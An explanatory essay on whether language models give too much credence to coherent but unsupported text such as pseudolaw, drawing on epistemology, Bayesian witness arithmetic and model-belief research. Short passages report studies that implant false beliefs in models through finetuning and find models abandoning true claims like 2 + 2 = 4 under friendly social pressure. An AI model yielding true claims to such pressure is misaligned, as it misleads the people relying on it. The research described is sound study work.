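# Internal coherence and external support in how language models form beliefs

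## What it means for a language model to believe something, and what can support a belief

The internal coherence of a body of text is the degree to which its claims are consistent with and support one another. External support for a claim is evidence from outside that text, such as an observation, a working test or an independent source. A body of text can be very coherent and have no external support, as with pseudolaw, legal-sounding doctrine that courts reject. Its proponents write essays, glossaries and template affidavits in a shared vocabulary and cite one another as authorities, so someone who read only those documents would keep finding confirmation of each doctrine. A tax statute is often less coherent, because it has exceptions, it fits badly with older provisions, and judges disagree about parts of it. But it has external support, since anyone can observe courts enforcing it.

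Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from both sorts of text, but only from the text, and don't observe what happens in court. This raises the question of whether they give the pseudolegal documents too much credence because those documents agree so well with one another.

### Training, prompts and retrieval

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". To write, the program picks a fairly probable token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

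P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, raises the probability that the model assigns to the texts in a corpus (a very large collection of texts). The model takes the opening of a passage and predicts the next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. This objective does not depend on whether a text is true, so a line from a pseudolegal essay counts as much as a line from a statute.

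The probability of a text is a different thing from confidence in what the text asserts. After the words "The affidavit goes on to claim that", a model with an excellent grasp of the law ought to put high probability on bad law. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the continuations that amount to yes, call the total as(p), do the same for no, call it ds(p), and define the model's credence in p, its strength of belief, as

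cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assigns 60% of the probability to assent, 20% to dissent and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This measure captures only what shows in the model's answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail on a model able to lie.

Finetuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of texts or examples. The model can keep learning to predict the next token, using new documents, or it can learn from human ratings. In the second method, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people rated highly. Developers use this method to turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

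The prompt is the text the model reads when someone uses it, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents they paste in. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieved pages differ from the rest of the prompt in who chose them, since on the open web a ranking program selects them from pages that anyone could have published.

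### When a model counts as believing a claim

Under a workable behavioural definition, a language model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, uses it in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. This leaves open whether models have minds. The definition follows the framework of Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Believe It or Not* measures belief depth, the extent to which a claim that researchers have implanted in a model behaves like ordinary knowledge. One implanted falsehood is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. A model that believes this will do more than repeat it on request. It will also write code for a smart oven that assumes this temperature, and stand by the figure when someone argues against it. The paper also tests whether the model's internal activations for the claim resemble its activations for known truths.

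Some researchers object to saying that language models have beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes two well-known statements of this objection. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word sequences together without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the objection confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs accurate beliefs about firms to make one. Similarly, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They conclude that the question is largely empirical, and they grant that some settings put little pressure on a system to be accurate. Pseudolaw looks like such a setting, because knowing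 what courts do helps a model predict a judgment but not the next paragraph of an essay by someone who is wrong about courts.

The best evidence that the concept of belief is useful for language models comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For the most capable models, this number ordered the cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse for weaker models. The concept therefore works for predicting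 behaviour, at least on one-off decisions of this kind, but Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept these results and still deny that the models have anything that deserves to be called belief.

A belief's persistence under challenge has to be a matter of degree. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed 16 models to give up five very secure claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used social pressure and general scepticism, but no evidence against the claims themselves. Some models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, accepted that Barcelona is the capital once the conversation had established that user and model were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which those models gave up the claims. If belief required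 a claim to survive every challenge, some of these models would not believe arithmetic. A test of a false claim therefore means little unless a comparable true claim has gone through the same test.

### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

A coherence norm is a rule about how beliefs ought to fit together, such as the rule that nobody should believe both p and not-p. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such norms do not apply to a model that has only gone through pretraining. They say that the standard of correctness for a belief is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. The standard for a pretrained model's internal states is instead how well they help predict the training text. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would only be a means to prediction, and a simpler,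 false picture would meet the standard better if it predicted the text better. They conclude that these states are not beliefs. The training text is also full of contradictions, so a model that captured it faithfully might well give both p and not-p a credence above 50%. Requiring coherence would then make the model worse at predicting the text. They argue that people differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

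The investor example does not refute this argument, because Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model may represent the world accurately. They deny that a pretrained model's states are defective when false.

Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the conclusion to every model. Finetuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for a model's internal states, as can input from a camera or training on a corpus selected for its truth. Coherence norms then apply, and a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce shows why. A set of credences can be scored by adding up their squared distances from the truth, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0, so that a lower score is better. Credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, whichever claim is true. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the probability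 axioms, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however the world turns out. A system that aims at truth therefore has reason to be coherent. The main weakness, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, is that human raters reward what they believe to be true. A rater who has absorbed the same bad sources as the model provides no independent check.

Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, list coherence as one of four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, along with accuracy, uniformity across subject matter, and use in producing the output. They ask what a model believes if it gives one verdict on "seven is larger than two" and a very different one on "two is smaller than or equal to seven". Their position conflicts less with that of Hofweber and colleagues than it seems to. If a pretrained model assents both to p and to not-p, Hofweber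 and colleagues would say it has broken no rule, while Herrmann and Levinstein would say it has no clear belief about p for a rule to govern. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four requirements and found strong accuracy in large models but only moderate coherence.

A model can also end up incoherent when every author in its corpus is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three items. The first puts a above b above c, the second b above c above a, and the third c above a above b. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. If a model believes each sentence to the degree given by the share of authors who assert it, and asserts whatever has a majority, it will assert all three, which cannot all be true. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained small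 models on an artificial language with simulated authors of this kind. The models' degrees of belief roughly matched the share of authors who held each view, even where this made the models inconsistent.

Betz and Richardson then had the models write out the consequences of their own beliefs and train on the result, which removed much of the inconsistency. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), their follow-up, found that such self-training also brought the credences closer to satisfying the probability axioms. Betz and Richardson regard this as an epistemic improvement, and in one respect it is, since an inconsistent set of claims must contain an error. But the models generated the new text themselves, so their beliefs came to agree better with one another without any new information about the items.

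Incoherence is still a useful warning that a model may be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models obey the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an outcome must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models, and models were more likely to be wrong about items on which they were persistently incoherent. However, coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a model could believe pseudolaw and still be perfectly coherent.

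### Coherence and justification in epistemology

Philosophers have long argued about whether coherence can justify a belief. The argument usually starts from a regress, in which a belief needs a reason, that reason needs another, and so on. Foundationalists hold that the chain stops at beliefs whose support does not come from other beliefs. For Descartes these were self-evident truths. Later foundationalists require less, and allow experience to give a belief some initial support that further evidence can overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the main objections to foundationalism. Very little of what people reasonably believe follows from self-evident truths, and Donald Davidson argued that nobody had explained how an experience, which is not itself a belief, could justify one.

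Coherentists think that a whole system of beliefs is justified by how well its beliefs fit together, and that each belief is justified by belonging to the system rather than by a chain of other beliefs. Most modern coherentists do not think that coherence also makes a belief true. In an influential 1946 definition, C. I. Lewis called a set of claims coherent if each claim is more probable given all the others. An example is the set of claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these claims entails another, but any two make the third more likely. Laurence BonJour's later account uses several criteria, including consistency, the number and strength of inferential links, and the absence of unexplained anomalies, but does not settle how to weigh them against each other. A Harvard course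 handout, *Lecture 17* (2025), calls a full account of coherence an unsolved problem. This problem carries over to experiments on language models, where two researchers who both say they are varying coherence may be varying different things.

The isolation objection is that agreement within a system need not indicate anything about the world outside it. The handout illustrates this with Magic Feldman, an imaginary man who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the epistemologist Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs are fully coherent, so are Magic Feldman's, and on a pure coherence theory he is justified in believing that he is playing basketball while he sits at a desk. BonJour required the system to include beliefs about which of its members come from perception, but Magic Feldman could hold those beliefs too. A more promising answer includes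 experiences in the system alongside beliefs, so that Magic Feldman's beliefs no longer fit with the rest of his system. Most influential coherentists have made a similar concession, and many of their theories amount to weak foundationalism, in which coherence can strengthen the support a belief already has but cannot create support by itself. A model pretrained on text is in a position uncomfortably close to Magic Feldman's, since its corpus contains both reports of real observations and equally fluent reports of observations that nobody made.

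The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there are others that are just as coherent but contradict it. If coherence were enough for justification, people who held any of these systems would be justified. The standard reply, in the handout's version, accepts this: each person's beliefs are justified for that person, given everything else the person believes. This has some appeal as an account of who is being reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a pseudolegal affidavit will work. Pseudolaw and tax law can both be elaborate and orderly, but only tax law describes what a judge will do.

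### The question, and why it needs three answers

Let D be a set of documents that assert a claim. Someone who knew how those documents came to exist could ask how much more likely D would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By Bayes' theorem that ratio fixes how far D should move anyone's confidence. The model gives D too much credence when

log-odds after D − log-odds before D > log [ P(D | claim true) / P(D | claim false) ]

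where the log-odds of a credence c are log(c / (1 − c)). The "before" term reflects the claim's prior plausibility, how likely the model found it to begin with. If pseudolegal authors would have written the same essays whatever the courts did, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and any rise in confidence is excess. (Agreement among reports can be strong evidence when the reports are independent, so the right-hand side is not always small.) To show that coherence is responsible for the excess, an experimenter has to hold the independent evidence fixed, vary how well the documents agree, and see whether the model's confidence follows.

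What counts as a model's belief, and what can support it, may depend on whether documents reach the model through training, the prompt or retrieval, because the same documents have different effects by each route. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used texts about fictional celebrities that always gave the name before the description. When they finetuned the model on these texts and asked for the name that matched a description, accuracy was near zero. When they put all the texts in the prompt instead, it was close to perfect. On a larger invented hierarchy of categories, with many related facts, finetuning alone did produce some correct reversals, possibly because the model could use those related facts to reach the answer. This weakly suggests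 that finetuning stores connected claims in the weights differently from isolated sentences.

Slocum and colleagues found that a model would use a false claim from its prompt quite widely but often dropped it under pressure, while claims trained in with many varied documents usually held unless they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model's credence can also shift within one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and about half the variation in the probabilities a model then gave for that case depended on which piece of its own reasoning it was continuing from. So it makes sense to distinguish what the weights support from what a model believes after reading a particular text.

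Retrieval can bring a model's own answer into conflict with the text it retrieves. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) writes the model's own answer as P(a | q), for answer a and question q, and its answer after reading retrieved text c as P(a | q, c). Problems arise when the retrieved text is wrong and the second answer overrides the first. Retrieval systems are built on the assumption that the retrieved text is more reliable than the model's own answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that often it is not, citing a finding that 57% of web queries return contradicting paragraphs. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that manipulated text persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change often, even though models have more reason to resist it when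 the facts never change.

Each route also needs its own comparison. For training, the "before" in the inequality is the same model before finetuning, or an otherwise identical model trained on a different corpus. For a prompt, it is the same model without the documents. Retrieval adds a step, because the search system first chooses which pages the model will see. If it returns five copies of one essay, the model receives five documents that agree.

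## Agreeing witnesses: when coherence is evidence of truth

Agreement between reports can be very good evidence or no evidence at all. Philosophers usually approach the difference through a case that C. I. Lewis described in 1946, in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. The story may be improbable to begin with, and one report alone may do little to support it, but Lewis held that the agreement can make it very probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his reason, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". A mistaken witness could have told a great many different stories, so two mistaken witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one. Lewis compares such a coincidence to drawing repeatedly from a very large lot of marbles and getting the only white one every time.

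Lewis held that agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth only if each witness has some credibility, however slight, and the witnesses have not influenced one another. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) collects his remarks on the second condition. He noted that a novelist can make a story very coherent without making it any more likely to be true. And if agreement counted however it came about, unreliable witnesses who "fudged their stories into agreement" would be providing evidence for those stories, which Lewis thought absurd.

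### A worked example with ten suspects

Suppose a crime has ten suspects, exactly one of them is guilty, and nothing yet sets them apart. The probability that Smith did it is 0.1. With probability 0.3, a witness knows who did it and names that person. Otherwise the witness picks one of the ten names at random, and may hit on the right one by luck. The probability that a witness names Smith is then

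- if Smith is guilty: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37
- if Smith is innocent: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

Bayes' theorem weights these figures by the prior probabilities of guilt and innocence. After one report,

P(guilty) = (0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.07) = 0.037 / 0.100 = 37%

Two witnesses are independent, in the sense that matters here, if one report has no bearing on the other once Smith's guilt or innocence is given. Their probabilities then multiply. After two independent reports that name Smith,

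P(guilty) = (0.1 × 0.37²) / (0.1 × 0.37² + 0.9 × 0.07²) = 0.01369 / 0.01810 = 76%

and after three,

P(guilty) = (0.1 × 0.37³) / (0.1 × 0.37³ + 0.9 × 0.07³) = 0.005065 / 0.005374 = 94%

Smith is still probably innocent after the first report but probably guilty after the second, even though the second witness is no more reliable than the first.

If the second witness instead repeats whatever the first one said, the probability that both name Smith is the probability that the first does, which is 0.37 if Smith is guilty and 0.07 if not. The probability of guilt therefore stays at 37%, however many witnesses copy the first. Olsson credits the epistemologist Alvin Goldman with showing by Bayesian reasoning that witnesses who copy others add nothing. The same applies to journals that cite one another.

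Partial copying falls in between. Suppose the second witness copies half the time and otherwise testifies independently. Once the first witness has named Smith, the probability that the second does too is

- if Smith is guilty: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.685
- if Smith is innocent: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.535

so that

P(guilty) = (0.1 × 0.37 × 0.685) / (0.1 × 0.37 × 0.685 + 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.535) = 0.02535 / 0.05905 = 43%

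This is much closer to 37% than to 76%, because agreement is itself evidence of copying. A copyist always agrees with the first witness, while an independent witness agrees with probability 0.37² + 9 × 0.07² = 0.181, counting the case where both name the guilty person and the nine cases where both name the same innocent one. Once the two have agreed, the probability that the second was copying rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.181) = 85%. A reader who doesn't know whether the second witness is a copyist, and puts the chance at one half, should also arrive at 43%.

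Finally, suppose that no witness ever knows who did it. Each then names Smith with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or not. For any number n of agreeing reports,

P(guilty) = (0.1 × 0.1ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ) = 10%

Twenty such witnesses would be very unlikely to agree, but their agreement would be just as unlikely if Smith were guilty as if he were innocent.

Lewis's marbles suggest that agreement should count for more when there are more ways to be wrong. The model confirms this. Here a witness still knows the answer with probability 0.3, and only the number of equally likely answers changes:

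| Possible answers | Before any report | One report | Two independent reports | Three independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 78% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 76% | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 95% | 99.9% |

The effect depends on mistaken witnesses giving different answers. If a rumour leads witnesses who know nothing to name Smith half the time, a witness names him with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if he is guilty and 0.35 if he is innocent. Two agreeing reports then bring the probability of guilt to only 28%, and three to 42%. The witnesses share a reason for making the same mistake even though they never spoke to each other, and a reader who doesn't know about the rumour will take their agreement for much better evidence than it is.

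### Defining and measuring coherence

In symbols, Lewis's definition of coherence, or congruence as he called it, requires for every claim Aᵢ in a set A₁ to Aₙ that

P(Aᵢ | all the other claims) > P(Aᵢ)

Olsson describes a case where this definition fails. In a certain town, the students are exactly the people who like to party, and the people in their eighties are exactly the people who watch birds. A very small number of students are in their eighties. The four claims are that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim is certain given the other three, so the set is congruent. But the first two claims make the last two very unlikely, and few people would call the story coherent.

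BonJour's criteria are, in full:

1. A coherent system of beliefs must be logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more it is probabilistically consistent, which means roughly that it avoids beliefs that it also represents as improbable.
3. Inferential connections between beliefs add to coherence, in proportion to their number and strength.
4. Coherence falls if the system divides into parts with few connections between them.
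5. Unexplained anomalies reduce coherence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, under the third criterion, a larger system will tend to count as more coherent simply because it has room for more connections. A movement could then make its doctrine count as more coherent just by publishing more of it. One possible fix is to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

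More recent work tries to express coherence as a number. The measure that Olsson and David Glass proposed is the overlap between claims:

C₁ = P(all the claims are true) / P(at least one is true)

Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with one another:

C₂ = P(all the claims are true) / [P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)]

When two witnesses both name Smith, C₁ is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, its maximum, and C₂ is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If a third witness also names Smith, C₁ stays at 1 and C₂ rises to 100. Olsson suggests that C₁ measures how much claims agree and C₂ measures how striking their agreement is.

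Both measures, like nearly all the others in the literature, depend only on the contents of the reports. The probability of guilt is 76% if the second witness is independent and 37% if the second witness copies the first, but the contents are the same, so the measures give the same value in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs to know or guess how the reports came about.

Adding to a story can also make it more coherent but less likely to be true. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses an example by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield. A detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Including the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together better, but it also adds a claim, and adding a claim to a set can never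 raise the probability that all the claims are true. Klein and Warfield concluded that greater coherence does not make truth more likely.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this compares the wrong probabilities. We should compare how probable the claims are given the reports in their favour, and the longer story has an additional report. In their example, one reliable witness says that Dunnit sped away from a robbery, another says that he owns the right type of gun, and a third says that he deposited a large sum the next day. All three claims together, given three reports, are more probable than the first two given two reports. The reply succeeds, but only when the additional claim has its own witness. If an author invents a twin to explain away a difficulty, the story becomes more coherent but less probable, because nothing supports the twin.

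### Whether agreement can create credibility from nothing

BonJour accepted Lewis's condition that the reports be independent but rejected the condition that they have some initial credibility. He thought the witness example itself showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", because enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. If reports must have some credibility before they agree, coherentism gives way to the weak foundationalism that BonJour wanted to avoid.

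In 1997 Michael Huemer proved that, on a natural reading of the terms, BonJour was wrong. Write A for the claim, and E₁ and E₂ for two reports of it. The proof assumes that A is neither certain nor impossible, and makes two further assumptions:

- No individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- Conditional independence: given that A is true, E₁ makes no difference to the probability of E₂, and likewise given that A is false.

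By Bayes' theorem, the first assumption means that each report is equally probable whether A is true or false, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1. By the second assumption, the ratio for both reports together is the product of the separate ratios, which is also 1. So P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), and the same holds for any number of reports. The 10% case above is an example. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related things, such as one who says that Robert has a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal.

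If witnesses' reports carry no credibility individually, twenty witnesses can independently name the same one of ten suspects without changing the probability that he is guilty. Many people find this hard to believe. Drawing on Shogenji and Olsson, Roche argues in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that they are imagining witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars. Such a witness names Smith with probability 0.5 if he is guilty. If he is innocent, a liar has nine false names to choose from, so the probability is 0.5 / 9 = 0.056. One report then raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%, so each report has plenty of credibility on its own. For a report to carry none, the witness must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

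This also suggests a more favourable reading of BonJour. Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that by "no credibility" BonJour meant that a claim has a probability of 0.5 given a report of it, and by "negative credibility" that the probability is below 0.5. Read this way, BonJour is partly right. The witnesses in the worked example have negative credibility, since a claim that one of them reports is more likely false than true, but two agreeing reports make it probable. He went too far in extending this to known habitual liars. If 95% of witnesses lie and 5% tell the truth, one report lowers the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 5%, and a second lowers it to about 2%.

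Roche mainly argues that coherentists can accept individual credibility while denying that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and who believes that the President is in New York. Someone who knew about the power could treat Norman's belief as good evidence. A coherentist can agree and still say that Norman's belief is unjustified, because nothing else he believes supports it. This defends coherentism as a theory of justification, but it does not change the arithmetic. How much a set of documents should change someone's beliefs still depends on whether each document has any connection with the facts.

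Others reject the assumptions of the proof. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* explains why Huemer came to think the 1997 argument was mistaken. One complaint is that conditional independence is too strict. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derives a condition under which two sources can together raise the probability of a claim although neither does so alone. For example, suppose that if Smith is guilty, both witnesses name him in 10% of cases and neither does in the rest, while if he is innocent, each independently names him 10% of the time. One report has probability 0.1 either way, so it does not change the probability of guilt. Two reports have probability 0.1 if he is guilty and 0.01 if he is innocent, so they raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 53%. This requires something that coordinates the witnesses only when Smith is guilty. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling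 probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the results also do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem but disputes what philosophers have inferred from it. He describes seeing an odd shadow in his small son's room one night and dismissing it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter, who often played at make-believe, said "Oh, it's a snake". None of these events alone made him think there was a snake in the house, but together they led him to search the room, where he found one. Poston thinks the coherence of the reports made him see that each had been evidence. Under the theorem, the agreement of reports is relevant only if the individual reports are, but nobody has to be moved by the individual reports first.

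One reply is that a perfect reasoner would have become very slightly more confident at each step. Poston answers that a rational person need not do so. People take many things for granted, such as that a coin from a jar of change is fair. Someone who gives fairness a probability of 1 can never learn otherwise by Bayesian updating, even after 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. They have to revise the assumption itself, and noticing that reports cohere can prompt the same kind of revision. This plausibly explains how people come to take reports seriously, but it does little to show that coherence is evidence when the reports have no connection with the truth. The children's remarks were good evidence because the children were more likely to make them if there was a snake, whether or not their father had noticed this.

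### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

Two impossibility results show that no measure of coherence can guarantee that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. This holds even when every witness is independent and has some credibility, as Lewis required.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four principles cannot all hold:

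- Coherence is a property of sets of claims of any size.
- Any two sets can be ranked by coherence, and the rankings are transitive.
- How coherent a set is depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.
- The more coherent a set is, the more confident one should be that it is true, other things being equal.

They assume independent sources that are all equally reliable, without being perfect. Let x be the probability that a source reports a claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. A low x means a reliable source. For three claims, let a₀ be the prior probability that none is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. Then

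P(all true | all reported) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true, if x = 0.1 | All true, if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 65% | 15% |

With reliable sources, two false reports are so rare that the large a₂ of the second set hardly matters, and the second set is more probable. With less reliable sources, a₂ matters much more, and the first set is more probable. The two sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, so the prior cannot explain this reversal. A coherence measure must rank one set as at least as coherent as the other. The measure depends only on the claims, so its ranking cannot change with x, which describes the sources. Any ranking will therefore be wrong for one kind of source.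 Bovens and Hartmann think that the second principle is the weakest, and that some pairs of sets may have no ranking.

Olsson's theorem, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns two witnesses who report the same claim. Olsson fixes the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable and lets the prior probability of the claim vary. For any measure of coherence that scores some of these agreements higher than others, Olsson shows how to find a case in which the more coherent reports are less likely to be true.

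A model of his that Poston sets out shows how this can happen. Either both witnesses are perfectly reliable, with probability R, or both guess, and a guessing witness asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior, p. After two agreeing reports the probability of the claim is

[R + p²(1 − R)] / [R + p(1 − R)]

With R = 0.3, the probability that the claim is true, given that the witnesses agree, is 83% for a prior of 10%, 73% for a prior of 50%, and 93% for a prior of 90%. Shogenji's measure gives these agreements scores of 10, 2 and about 1.1, so as the score falls, the probability first falls and then rises. This happens because agreement on an unlikely claim is strong evidence that the witnesses are reliable, while a likely claim stays likely whether or not they are.

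These results rule out a strict rule that more coherent sets are always more probable, but not a rough rule that they usually are. The Stanford entry reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. Critics of the results against the strict rule also dispute what should be held fixed when comparing two sets, but if enough is held fixed, coherence will go with truth by definition. All of this concerns witnesses who are independent and somewhat credible, and when they are neither, even the rough rule has no support.

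### Treating a loss of coherence as a warning

Coherence can also help someone decide what evidence to accept. Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* begins with two episodes from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The statistics were strong, but physicists doubted the result because it conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable. The other episode began in 1913, when Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was slightly off because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values but discounted them for disagreeing with Millikan's, which delayed the correction for decades.

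To find out when such caution helps, Trpin and Justin simulated agents who learn about a small artificial world. The simplest version has four features, which are whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The agents know which features influence which, but have to learn the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds, they receive a batch of observations and calculate revised probabilities. Ordinary agents always adopt the revision. Coherence agents first find the most probable state of the world under the old and the new probabilities, for example cloudy, raining, sprinkler off and grass wet. They adopt the revision only if this state is at least as coherent as before. Trpin and Justin measured coherence with Shogenji's measure, the overlap measure and a combination of the two, and got much the same results with all three.

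They scored the agents by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an agent's probabilities Q match the true probabilities P and grows as they move apart:

D = Σ P(s) × log[P(s) / Q(s)], summed over all states s

When random errors corrupted 30% of the observed values and the agents started out nearly right, the coherence agents ended up closer to the truth by 0.59 on average, because they had rejected a lot of bad evidence. With errors in only 5% of the values, the advantage disappeared, and agents who started with poor estimates did slightly worse because they also rejected the evidence that would have corrected them.

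The researchers then replaced the random errors with a consistent bias by drawing some observations from a second world with altered probabilities, as if a sprinkler manufacturer had paid for studies that play down the effect of rain. The filter almost never helped. The average loss was small, at most 0.14 in the four-feature world, but in some runs a coherence agent moved steadily away from the truth while an ordinary agent approached it. A loss of coherence is a fair sign of random errors because they tend to conflict with one another and with a roughly correct picture. A consistent bias may not conflict with anything, so the filter sometimes accepted the biased evidence and rejected the good evidence.

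If anything, this test was lenient, because the most probable state was less coherent in the biased world than in the true one. Trpin and Justin designed it this way to separate the effect of bias from the effect of coherence. Pseudolaw reverses that relation, since it is often tidier than the law. A reader who started from pseudolegal texts and rejected whatever made their beliefs less coherent would have a reason to reject the court judgments.

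### A benchmark for overweighting coherence

In the witness model, someone gives coherence too much weight when they count dependent reports as independent. The ratio P(D | claim true) / P(D | claim false), from the inequality in the previous section, determines how much the documents should change a reader's belief. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.37 / 0.07 = 5.29 for one witness and 5.29ⁿ for n independent witnesses, but it remains 5.29 for one witness and any number of copyists.

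A reader who treats one copyist as a second independent witness therefore reaches 76% when the evidence supports 37%. If the second witness copies half the time, the second report should multiply the odds by 0.685 / 0.535 = 1.28, which gives 43%, but a reader who multiplies them by 5.29 still reaches 76%. Ten reports that all derive from one witness still support only 37%, but a reader who takes them as independent will put the odds of Smith's guilt at nearly two million to one.

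Misjudging how reliable each source is is a separate mistake. If no witness knows anything but a reader thinks each has a 30% chance of knowing, a single report raises the reader's confidence from 10% to 37%. Coherence plays no part in that rise, since there is no other report to agree with. To tell the two mistakes apart, an experimenter has to compare a reader's confidence after one document with the same reader's confidence after several that share its origin. Confidence after the first document shows how much the reader trusts the source, and any further rise comes from counting the source again.

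The benchmark also depends on what the reader could have known. A reader with good reason to think that two witnesses never met would reasonably be 76% confident, even if one had secretly copied the other. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter can tell the reader who copied whom and check whether the reader's confidence drops back to 37%.

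## Small models trained on correct and on consistently wrong mathematics

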